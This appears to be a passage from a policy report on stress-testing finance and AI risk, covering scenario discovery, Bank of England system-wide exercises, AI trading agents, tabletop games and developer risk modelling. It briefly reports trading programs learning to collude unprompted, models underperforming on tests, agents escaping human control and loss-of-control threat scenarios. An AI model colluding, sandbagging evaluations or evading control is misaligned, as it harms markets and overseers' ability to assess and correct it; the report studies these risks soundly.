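Analysts often use an algorithm called the patient rule induction method (PRIM) to find what the failures have in common. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for transport planners, the algorithm starts with all the runs and tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range. It makes the cut that most increases the concentration of failures in the remaining runs, then repeats the process. The result is a "box", a set of ranges such as "an outage of more than three days, with agents handling more than 70 per cent of payments".

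### Coverage and density

Two measures describe how well a box captures the failures:

*coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures*

*density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box*

Suppose a bank plans to process payments by hand whenever its AI provider fails. Its supervisor builds a simple model of the backlog and runs it 1,000 times. The supervisor varies the length of the outage from 0 to 5 days, the share of payments that AI agents normally handle from 20 to 100 per cent, and the number of trained staff from 20 to 170. The plan fails in 100 runs.

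| Conditions | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage over 3 days, agents handle over 70% of payments | 150 | 80 | 80% | 53% |
| The same, with fewer than 90 trained staff | 70 | 60 | 60% | 86% |

The first description covers four in five of the failures, but nearly half of the runs it covers are harmless. A much larger share of the runs covered by the second description are failures, but it misses 40 failures instead of 20.

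The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the tight box to the wide one adds 80 runs, 20 failures and 60 false alarms. If the supervisor gives every run equal weight, the wider box is worth using when a missed failure does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. A bank can report monthly on its dependence on agents with little effort, so the supervisor could ask this of every bank in the wide box. An order to hire staff is expensive, and a bank could reasonably object if the plan worked in half of the runs that resembled its situation. The supervisor could reserve that order for banks in the tight box.

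The tight box is also more useful to a supervisor considering a remedy, because it includes the number of staff, which the bank can change. However, each extra condition makes a box harder to explain. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial that follows early work by Bryant and Lempert, gives an extreme case. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest. The first box contained 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density was 100 per cent. But its coverage was only 51 per cent, and it needed conditions on six inputs, more than most boards would remember.

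A density of 53 per cent would mean that the plan has a 53 per cent chance of failing in a long outage only if real conditions were spread across the ranges in the same way as the sample.

### The Dutch central bank's search

Economists have only recently applied the method to the whole economy. Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) used it in a Dutch central bank working paper, *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, to find which combinations of financial shocks would push euro-area growth and inflation to levels a central bank wants to avoid.

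Their model is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past. It covers inflation, economic growth and a short-term interest rate, and its inputs are six financial variables:

- the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar
- euro-area share prices
- the extra yield on risky corporate bonds
- the average gap between euro-area and German government bond yields
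- the yield on ten-year American government bonds
- the price of bitcoin

Kwakkel and colleagues used data for 2000 to 2025 to estimate a non-linear model, in which the effect of a shock can depend on the level of interest rates.

They drew 10,000 combinations of shocks to the six inputs, all striking in the same quarter, and treated every draw as equally likely. For each draw, the model predicted growth and inflation a year later. They looked for runs in which growth was at least 1 percentage point below its assumed normal rate of 1 per cent and inflation was more than 1 point away from its 2 per cent target. Such a run was stagflation if inflation was high, or a deflationary recession if it was low.

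They repeated the exercise with several versions of the model. The three main ones differ in how many past quarters they take into account:

| Version | Runs of interest | Most informative conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | None |
| Medium | 16, all deflationary recessions | Share prices fall by 30 to 50%, and the euro rises by up to 20% |
| Small | 864, of both kinds | American bond yields rise by 1 to 2 points, and the euro-area bond gap narrows by 0.4 to 2 points |

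The box for the medium version contained all 16 runs of interest. For the small version, a box with conditions on four inputs contained about two-thirds of the 864 runs of interest. A box with conditions on only two inputs contained 774 of them, or 90 per cent, but at a lower density. Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that planners who make a scenario too specific risk overlooking other combinations that are just as harmful.

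Scenario writers would be most likely to miss the combination from the small version. A narrower gap between euro-area and German yields usually means that investors trust the weaker governments more, so few people would include it in a stress scenario. Kwakkel and colleagues suggest that it could accompany a worldwide rise in yields that also affects German bonds. The medium version's combination is less surprising because, as they point out, share prices fell and the euro rose after the American tariff announcements of April 2025.

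They claim that common approaches may overlook such scenarios, because planners select a few topical or plausible ones in advance. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. To do so, they would have needed a second team to write scenarios by hand for the same question, and then compared the two sets.

The paper also concludes that large models which fit past data well tend to understate extreme outcomes, but its robustness check weakens this conclusion. Re-estimating the large version with a Bayesian method, which pulls the coefficients towards simple patterns, produced many runs of interest, most of them stagflation. The firmest result is that the answer depends heavily on the model. A central bank that had used only the original large version would have found no runs of interest among 10,000.

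### Limits for advanced AI

A search can explore only the futures that its model can represent. The payments model above includes an outage, a workload and a number of staff, but it does not include criminals, so no number of runs would produce the invoice fraud in the earlier narrative.

The ranges also reflect judgements that readers can easily overlook. In all 16 runs of interest in the medium Dutch model, share prices fell by at least 30 per cent in one quarter. The largest quarterly fall since 2000 was 24 per cent, so the model would have produced no runs of interest if Kwakkel and colleagues had kept to the historical range. They chose a wider range partly because international guidance for bank supervisors includes a 50 per cent fall. Supervisors have no comparable guidance on how fast AI could displace office workers.

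Treating every draw as equally likely is an assumption about probabilities, though analysts might not recognise it as one. Suppose an analyst samples the doubling time of METR's time horizon evenly between 3 and 12 months. The doubling time is then under 4.8 months in 20 per cent of the runs. Another analyst samples the number of doublings per year evenly between 1 and 4. This covers the same range of speeds, but the doubling time is now under 4.8 months in half of the runs.

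The most serious problem is that economists have no accepted model of how AI capability affects the economy. *GATE* (2025) links investment in AI to automation and growth, and its documentation encourages users to vary the assumptions widely. But the documentation presents the model as a contribution to a debate and lists possible extensions, including one to test whether a shortage of data would slow automation. Korinek and Suh's model of wages, described earlier, has no banks. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal to use these methods in AI governance, reports no examples of computational exploratory modelling in that field. The method's record in other fields is therefore only indirect evidence that it would work for AI.

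Defenders of the method can answer that hand-written scenarios have the same weaknesses. People who write scenarios by hand also rely on a model of how the world works and a sense of what is too extreme to include, but they rarely write either down. With a computer model, critics can at least see the assumptions and change them. This is a good but partial answer, because a board may give "10,000 scenarios" too much weight if every run shares the same mistake.

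Defenders can also partly answer the objection about ranges. If the supervisor in the payments example allowed outages of up to ten days, a larger share of runs would fail, but the backlog would still take about three days to become dangerous. Conditions for failure are therefore more reliable than counts of failures, provided the original range was wide enough to include some failures. Published forecasts could help set the ranges. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single figures to optimise around.

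Analysts can treat the choice of model as one more uncertain input. If a plan fails under the same conditions in two models with different accounts of automation, the supervisor has more reason to take those conditions seriously. But the models need to be truly different. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that if several organisations adapt one shared base model, failures missing from that model could affect all of them at once.

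A supervisor can also skip modelling how AI affects the economy, and instead vary job losses, pay cuts and house prices directly to find which combinations would take a bank below its capital standard. The calculation from those inputs to a capital ratio is much better understood than the effect of AI on jobs. Experts can then use the narratives to discuss separately whether AI could cause such a combination. This is probably the most useful application today, because the results can help a supervisor amend a plan, or compare it with alternatives, before anyone agrees on how AI will affect the economy.

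Before the analysts run any model, someone who did not help build it should write down several ways the plan could fail. If the model cannot represent one of them, the analysts can add what is missing.

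## Testing how institutions, markets and AI agents react

Most of the tests described so far apply a fixed shock to a bank or a plan. In a real crisis, institutions change the shock by reacting to it. They sell assets, withdraw credit or move to another supplier, often at the same time, and each then faces worse conditions than it prepared for.

### When everyone sells

Suppose ten investment funds each own shares worth £100m, bought with £25m of their investors' money and £75m of debt. Their lenders require the investors' stake to be at least 20 per cent of each fund's assets. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, each fund's assets are worth £90m and its investors' stake falls to £15m, or 16.7 per cent. A fund can return to 20 per cent by selling £15m of shares and using the money to repay debt.

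A test of one fund would end there, and the fund would pass. But all ten funds are selling the same shares. If every £50m of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent, the first round of sales pushes the funds below 20 per cent again, and they have to sell more.

| | Sales by the ten funds | Share price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | | 100.0 |
| Initial shock | | 90.0 |
| First wave | £150m | 87.3 |
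| Second wave | £90m | 85.7 |
| Third wave | £46m | 84.9 |
| Fourth wave | £21m | 84.6 |
| All later waves | £17m | 84.3 |

Each fund ends up losing over £14m instead of £10m. The waves of selling shrink in this case because the market can absorb the sales. If every £25m of sales lowered the price by 1 per cent, the first wave would lower the price by 6 per cent and force the funds to sell another £180m, more than in the first wave.

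Whether the selling fades or accelerates therefore depends on who is willing to buy. A supervisor cannot learn this by testing the sellers one at a time. The damage can also spread beyond the funds. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that households and companies could find it harder to borrow if banks and other investors cut their risks at the same time.

### How a system-wide exercise works

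In a *system-wide exploratory exercise*, a supervisor asks many kinds of firms how they would respond to the same shock, then shows them the combined effect of their answers. The Bank of England does this in two rounds.

Before the first round, officials collect data on what the firms own and owe, and use it to design the scenario. Each firm then reports what it would sell, borrow or withdraw, and why. Officials add up the answers and check whether those from firms that deal with each other match. For example, if a fund expects to borrow more from its bank, officials check whether the bank expects to lend. For the second round, they worsen the scenario to reflect the firms' actions and ask again.

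In the example of the ten funds, the funds would report sales of £150m in the first round. Officials would then lower the share price to 87.3, and the funds would report another £90m of sales in the second round. The two rounds would capture about three-quarters of the eventual sales. Further rounds would capture most of the rest, but they are slow. The Bank's first exercise took a year from the start of round one to the final report.

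No firm passes or fails, and the Bank does not publish individual results, so firms have less reason to hide a weakness. But the exercise gives the supervisor little basis for ordering a particular firm to hold more capital.

### The first British exercise

The Bank of England (2024) tested how banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, about 50 in all, would react to a two-week market shock. In the scenario, geopolitical tensions raise the yields on gilts (British government bonds) by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults.

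Investors other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a position loses value. Most could meet them by handing over bonds they already held. Rebuilding their reserves caused more trouble. Pension schemes, for example, had to put £16.5 billion into the leveraged funds that many of them use to hedge their promises to pensioners. They raised much of it by selling assets from lists agreed in advance, whatever the price.

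Corporate bonds came under the most pressure. Firms wanted to sell roughly £7.5 billion of high-quality sterling bonds, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion until other buyers arrived. Five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that £4 billion. The Bank concluded that this market could suddenly become illiquid, meaning sellers would find buyers only at much lower prices.

The exercise also showed that some fund managers were relying on loans that banks would not make. More than half of the managers thought they could raise cash through extra *repo*, a short-term loan secured on bonds. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have granted the extra loan. The Bank found this conflict only because it had asked both sides. It might have accepted the managers' plans if it had tested the funds alone, and a test of only the banks would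 have led it to regard their refusals as prudent.

It suggested that the expected fall in corporate bond prices would not have caused significant further sales, so it did not find a spiral like the one in the example above. This is only partly reassuring, because the firms were describing what they would do without any money at stake. The Bank noted that in a real crisis, banks' decision-makers might be more reluctant to buy. The sample also contained mostly large firms, and the banks started with unusually strong balance sheets.

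The most reassuring result, that the gilt market would keep working, was also the first to go out of date. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market on the exercise's starting date in October 2023, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut this lending by a tenth during a similar shock, hedge funds might sell up to another £5 billion of gilts. That would more than double the £4.7 billion of sales in the exercise and use up the banks' remaining willingness to buy. A supervisor who runs a similar exercise on AI should expect the amounts to go out of date quickly. The conflicts between firms' plans may last longer, because they come from how firms manage risk.

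### Private markets and an AI shock

The Bank of England launched its second system-wide exercise in December 2025. It covers private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to them directly. Over 40 firms volunteered. Companies owned by private equity employ about a tenth of Britain's private-sector workers, and the sector has grown so fast that it has never been through a long recession in its present form.

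The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a five-year crisis in which trade breaks down and energy prices soar. British output falls by 4 per cent, unemployment reaches 7.5 per cent and the Bank's interest rate peaks at 7 per cent. AI makes this worse in two ways. Investors expect it to disrupt software and service companies, so they mark down those with weak defences against it. Expensive energy and a shortage of hardware also slow the development of new models, which delays productivity gains that might have helped the recovery. Shares in British technology companies fall by half within two years.

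These effects can occur together because share prices depend on what investors think AI will eventually do. In private markets, the damage spreads more through lenders refusing to renew loans than through share prices. Suppose a fund owns a software company worth 120 that has borrowed 60, and lenders will lend up to half of a company's value. If the company's value falls to 70, they will renew only 35, and the fund must find the other 25 when the loan falls due. Many funds could face this shortfall in the same year, just as their own investors stop providing new money. A bank that tested its loans to only one such fund might assume that another lender would step in.

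The exercise should show how such lenders and investors affect one another, but it covers only some of the ways AI could cause a crisis. In the published scenario, unemployment comes from a recession rather than automation, and there is no trading by AI agents.

Claims Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Bank had not decided by October whether its next exercise would be about AI. The Bank's existing method would suit a collapse in AI valuations, which would unfold over weeks or months and give firms time to describe their responses. It would suit an outage less well, because the main question is how quickly services return. Trading by AI agents would be even harder to examine with questionnaires, because the agents may react within seconds and their owners may not know how they will react.

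### When systems stop working

The Bank tests disruption to services separately. In its 2027 test, it will use a frontier AI scenario to examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond and restore their services, according to Business Quarter. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks within two years.

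The cyber threat was growing before the latest models appeared. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Oakes cited over 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Those figures do not measure how much of the increase was due to AI. In its November 2026 report, the Bank also pointed to recent incidents in which people had struggled to control AI agents, whether the agents were acting alone or interacting with each other. It warned that shared technologies and providers were deepening the connections between firms.

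The Bank's 2022 cyber stress test, which used a scenario of corrupted data in retail payments, showed that the time limit in an operational test can conflict with safety. A bank that restarts before it can trust its records may meet the limit but pass the errors on to other banks.

Other banks may then refuse to exchange payments with it. Each refusal protects the bank that makes it, but if enough banks refuse, customers cannot pay one another even where every bank's computers work. Like the withdrawal of repo lending in the first system-wide exercise, this problem is hard to detect by testing each bank alone.

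The hurried patching described earlier could cause trouble in a similar way. Suppose ten banks use the same program and AI has just found a flaw in it. Each unpatched bank has a 1 per cent chance per day of being successfully attacked. The patch has a 2 per cent chance of being faulty and shutting down every bank that installs it.

If all ten banks install the patch immediately, an average of 0.2 banks suffer an outage, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all ten stop at once. If two install it first and the other eight wait three days to see whether it works, a faulty patch can stop only two. The wait adds an expected 0.24 successful attacks, so the average number of banks hit by an outage or an attack rises to 0.28. A bank considering only its own interests would wait if it feared the patch and install it at once if it feared an attack. A supervisor might accept the higher average to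 avoid losing all ten banks together. But if criminals could use AI to attack all eight waiting banks on the same night, the delay would no longer offer that protection. Supervisors can compare these choices only with a test that includes all the banks.

British firms and authorities are already rehearsing their responses to parts of this problem. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body, simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. The authorities planned their own exercise for December to test how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. The Bank of England is also updating CBEST, a programme in which security testers imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do.

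CBEST can show whether an attacker would get into one bank, the October simulation covers the failure of a shared supplier, and the December exercise covers the decisions of public authorities. None of the three alone could trace an attack from the first intrusion to the last delayed payment. The 2027 test could come closer if it made firms respond to each other's decisions to disconnect, as the second round of a system-wide exercise does.

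### AI agents that trade alike

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could amplify market swings by responding to the same information in similar ways, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Customers' deposits can already leave a bank quickly, as when Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in a day, and agents could move them faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

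The committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. But supervisors have reason to prepare. The deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank's "frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and doubted that humans could realistically check everything agents do, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

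"Herding" can mean that traders copy one another, or that they act alike without communicating because they interpret the same news in the same way. Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a certain announcement as a reason to sell. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the chance that more than 20 sell is below one in 1,000. If they all run on one model and all read the announcement the same way, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 sell.

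Agents built on different models may still act alike if they use the same data supplier, receive similar instructions or face similar risk limits. The first system-wide exercise found that many firms already measure risk in similar ways, often with data from the same recent crises, so a sudden rise in volatility could lead many of them to sell at once.

Published experiments give some reassurance about copying. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic laboratory task in which each trader receives a private but unreliable clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than human participants had, and followed the crowd less. However, they could be led to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable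 choice.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) set up markets in which traders knew an asset's underlying value, a design that often produces bubbles when people trade. Language models mostly kept the price near that value, but their strategies varied less than people's. This may be harmless while the models are right, but it could be dangerous if they share a mistake. The laboratory task would not reveal that danger because it gives each trader a separate clue, whereas a hundred copies of one model reading the same announcement in a real market would in effect share one.

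How AI agents trade seems to depend heavily on their instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira found that agents told to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers generally kept to those roles, and that their simulated market could produce bubbles. A supervisor may therefore learn more from how firms instruct their agents than from which models they use.

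*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, studies a different kind of system, in which trading programs learn by trial and error. Nobody had told the programs to collude and they could not communicate, but they learned to earn more than they would have in a competitive market, a result that testing one program alone would not have revealed.

The Bank is now examining AI portfolio managers in simulated markets through Project Logos, which it runs with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Supervisors can repeat such simulations thousands of times at little cost, but the results describe only the models and instructions tested. A firm may replace its model within months, and the new one may react differently to the same announcement. The simulations may also leave out human intervention. If prices fell sharply, many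 firms might switch off their agents, which would stop the agents' selling but also remove buyers.

Supervisors can test how durable a result is by repeating a simulation with several generations of models from different developers. If sales grow much larger in every version once most funds share a model or a risk limit, the supervisor has reasonable grounds to limit that dependence. If only one model sells this heavily, the result is useful to the firms that run it but is weak evidence of how its successors will behave. Either way, the supervisor needs to repeat the test when firms adopt new models, and to compare the results with records of what real agents did on volatile days.

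### Games about advanced AI

Tabletop exercises put people in the position of a finance minister dealing with an AI company whose failure would stop half the country's payments, or of two governments deciding whether to trust each other during an AI crisis. Simulated agents cannot show what real ministers and governments would do in these positions. The organisers write a starting situation, and referees announce the consequences of the players' decisions. The game then moves forward by hours, months or years. Afterwards the players discuss what they would have needed to know or do earlier.

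In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and leading technology companies over years of AI development. They invest in research and negotiate with one another, while facilitators use rules, dice and their own judgement to decide what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and reports that races between developers often destabilised the game world, that players reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that cybersecurity strongly influenced who led.

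RAND has run exercises on a much shorter crisis. In the one described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), players act as senior American officials after a large cyberattack in which AI systems are out of human control. At first they do not know who or what is responsible. Their options depend heavily on the answer, since threatening a foreign government is useless if no government ordered the attack. In the 1990s, RAND developed this "day after" format for nuclear crises. At the end, players usually return to the present and consider which preparations would have helped.

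In the AI Futures Project's game, players take the roles of political leaders, AI companies and AI systems. The group held about 25 tabletop exercises while writing AI 2027. The exercises helped the group think through how governments and companies might react to one another, which is difficult for a single author to imagine fairly.

A sceptic can object that the organisers of such games largely determine the results. They decide how fast AI improves, whether spying works and how much safety research slows a company down. If the rules reward whoever builds the most powerful system first, players will race, and readers will learn little about the world from a report that "races emerged". Facilitators also interpret the rules, often share a view of AI risk, and may write the account of the game. In that case, 43 games with related rules and overlapping facilitators provide much less evidence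 than 43 independent games would. The same caution applies to any agreement between AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's game, because both reflect the group's ideas about AI.

Defenders can reply that the rules do not determine everything. When different groups start from the same position and some cooperate while others race, the difference must come from the players or from chance. Critics can also change an assumption in the written rules and play again. These are good reasons to use games to find possible reactions, but not to estimate how often those reactions would occur. Estimating frequency would require players who resemble the real decision-makers and many games under different rules.

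The most reliable findings are those that someone can check outside the game. Suppose the players in a payments crisis cannot agree on who may order banks to disconnect an AI provider. The supervisor can look up who has that legal power, ask the banks how long disconnection would take, and call the provider's emergency contact to see whether anyone answers. A finding that the provider would recover within two days deserves less trust if a referee chose the recovery time. The organisers could run the crisis again with a second group of players, a different referee and a recovery time of two weeks, and keep the recommendations that both groups reach.

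## Testing AI developers and government preparedness

An AI developer could pass the kind of stress test that banks face while criminals use its model to shut down hospitals, because harm to other people does not appear on the developer's balance sheet. The developer's supervisor therefore has to measure that harm. Governments also need to test their own preparedness, because they would have to act if a developer's precautions failed.

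### Which parts of a bank test exist for AI

Supervisors can enforce a bank stress test because it has a common measure (the capital ratio), a pass mark and a remedy. Frontier AI testing has partial versions of all three.

Capability evaluations come closest to a common measure, because testers can give models from different companies the same set of tasks and record how many each completes. But a capability is a source of risk, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a score should be an input to a risk estimate, not a substitute for one. In the example of the invented bank, a score would correspond to the 80bn of mortgages, not to the losses on them. Two models with the same score could pose very different dangers if one developer limited access to 200 vetted security firms and the other sold it to anyone with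 a credit card.

If-then commitments add something like a pass mark and a remedy. A developer promises that if its model reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will take specified measures, such as stronger protection against theft. This doesn't require anyone to predict when the model will reach that capability. However, developers set their own thresholds, and Mengesha and colleagues report that these differ substantially between companies. Outsiders also have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers can also change their promises. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do, whereas a bank cannot lower its own capital requirement because a competitor holds less capital.

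The commitments also do not measure how much the promised safeguards reduce the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that without this measurement, nobody can show that the safeguards are sufficient. They favour risk modelling, which aims to estimate the harm itself.

| | Bank capital test | Capability evaluation | If-then commitment | Risk modelling |
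|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A recession, the same for every bank | A set of tasks | Usually a few broad threats | An attack or accident, step by step |
| Measure | Capital ratio | Task score | Signs of a dangerous capability | Likely harm in a year |
| Pass mark | A minimum set by the supervisor | None | A threshold set by the developer | A limit on harm, which regulators have yet to set |
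| Remedy | More capital, lower dividends or less risk | None | Safeguards chosen in advance | Enough safeguards to bring the estimate below the limit |

The remedy is the hardest part of bank stress testing to apply to AI developers. Capital absorbs losses of any kind, but a developer has to repair the particular weakness, restrict who can use the model or keep it off the market. It cannot do any of these things to copies it has already let people download.

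Other dangerous industries use fixed tests alongside estimates of probability. An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI but acknowledge that fixed tests are hard to design. People can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, whereas engineers can list the main ways a reactor might lose its coolant. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. Some models may also perform below their true ability during a test, a problem that doesn't arise when supervisors stress test a bank's mortgages.

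Touzet and colleagues also argue that the probability of some AI disasters must be zero, and call for research into systems that developers can prove are safe. This is stricter than the aviation standard in the United States, which allows catastrophic failures at a rate below one per billion flight hours. A regulator that insisted on zero today would in effect ban the most capable models, because nobody can prove they are safe. A ban may be the right decision for some risks, but the regulator should then justify the requirement as a ban.

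Developers can instead write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Touzet and colleagues cite, warned that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook contrary evidence. She thought it better to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is close to a reverse stress test.

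### Estimating the harm

Touzet and colleagues proposed that AI developers combine detailed scenarios with estimates of likelihood and harm, as nuclear engineers do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out how to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate.
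3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each part of the scenario changes as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty.

For cyber-attacks, Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its attacker, its target and its method. The lists they suggest would give 560 combinations, so they remove the unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and keep a few that cover the main ways in which AI could help attackers. They then estimate four quantities for each scenario:

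*expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success*

Suppose 50 criminal groups each try four times a year to steal money through banks' payment systems. They must enter a bank's network (a 20 per cent chance), reach the payment system (25 per cent) and move the money before anyone notices (40 per cent). All three steps succeed in 2 per cent of attempts, so 200 attempts a year lead to an average of four thefts. At £5m each, the expected loss is £20m a year.

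Now suppose AI attracts ten more groups, allows each to make ten attempts a year, and raises the first two probabilities to 30 and 35 per cent. The chance of success rises to 4.2 per cent and the expected loss to £126m. Each of the four quantities grows by a factor of at most two and a half, but the loss is over six times as large. Anyone examining the changes separately could easily underestimate their combined effect.

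The figures for attacks that use AI come mostly from experts. They assume that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one the attackers' AI can reliably complete, then estimate, for example, the chance that the attackers would get into the network. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts can revise their answers after discussing them as a group. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce an estimate such as a 10 per cent chance that losses will exceed £300m this year.

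Under the framework Touzet and colleagues describe, independent experts would audit the developer's estimate, and a regulator would compare it with a limit before the model is released. Suppose the regulator would tolerate £500m a year in extra losses from AI-enabled cybercrime. If the payment thefts represent a tenth of that risk, their share of the limit is £50m. In the example, AI adds £106m of losses, so the developer would have to show that its safeguards prevent more than half of that amount. Modelling cannot determine whether £500m is the right limit, and Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

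Murray and colleagues tried the method on nine cyber scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. But human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the others. In the scenario both groups assessed, the language models produced a lower estimate of total risk, with less uncertainty. The human experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. Their estimates also varied more when they imagined more capable AI, so the method's estimates are least certain for the models that would worry a regulator most.

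Murray and colleagues tested their review process by altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch gross errors, but it is weak evidence that the other nine figures were right. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

That caution is justified, because even the method's structure probably leaves out some of the risk. It treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier thefts would probably attract more attackers. It also probably underestimates total risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for gradual harms such as labour market disruption, so a bank supervisor could not use it to estimate mortgage losses from automation.

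The calculation resembles the one for loan losses, except that nearly every input is as poorly supported as the default rate of high earners who lose their occupation. Still, using numbers makes mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the recorded damage hardly changes, its authors have to explain why. For now, comparisons within a scenario, such as which step AI makes much easier, are probably more useful than the total.

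### What developers must do by law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring this kind of work. Touzet and colleagues note that it calls on developers who sign it to model systemic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also asks them to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. But developers write their own scenarios and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a regulator can't compare results across developers as it can across banks.

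The American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a common scenario or a pass mark. As enacted, California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit.

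Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues say it has applied since August 2026. Its practical effect may be small at first because, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

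An incident report is useful only if the government that receives it can find the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. Mengesha and colleagues argue that none of these laws specifies what a government needs for that.

### Ranking threats by likelihood

Governments usually decide what to prepare for with a risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread before or without showing symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues use this as an example of what goes wrong when a government builds its plans around a predicted threat.

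The example is weaker evidence against ranking than it first appears, because the register correctly listed a pandemic among the gravest threats to the country. The mistake was to prepare too narrowly for one kind of pandemic, and officials could have avoided it by writing several versions of the top-ranked threat.

Ranking has more serious problems for advanced AI. Experts' estimates differ so much that any position on the list is hard to defend. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the British register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. It treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

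But a government that ignores likelihood may spend its money badly. Suppose one piece of equipment would help in ten imagined disasters, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year, and another would help in only two, each with a 5 per cent chance. A government that only counted scenarios would choose the first, although the second is about 10,000 times more likely to be needed. Touzet and colleagues add that numerical estimates make it easier to compare threats, weigh costs against benefits and check predictions against later evidence.

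Governments can combine rankings of threats with tests of their ability to respond. Alongside its ranking, Britain runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests what the government could do in many kinds of emergency. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Rankings can guide spending on threats with a usable record, while capability tests can cover threats whose probability can only be guessed.

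### Planning around capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) apply this approach to AI. Their scenarios cover four classes of threat, each with its own three two-way axes from a list of six:

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the capability; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome; the actor is or is not authorised; AI acts alone or with human approval |
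| AI and biology | Someone does or does not intend the outcome; the actor is or is not authorised; few or many hold the capability |
| AI and cyber-attacks | Someone does or does not intend the outcome; few or many hold the capability; AI acts alone or with human approval |

Sampling every combination, as described earlier, would give 32 scenarios, though the paper's text gives 28 and one of its charts shows 29. The researchers then list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that people are already using.

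Raters consider each capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
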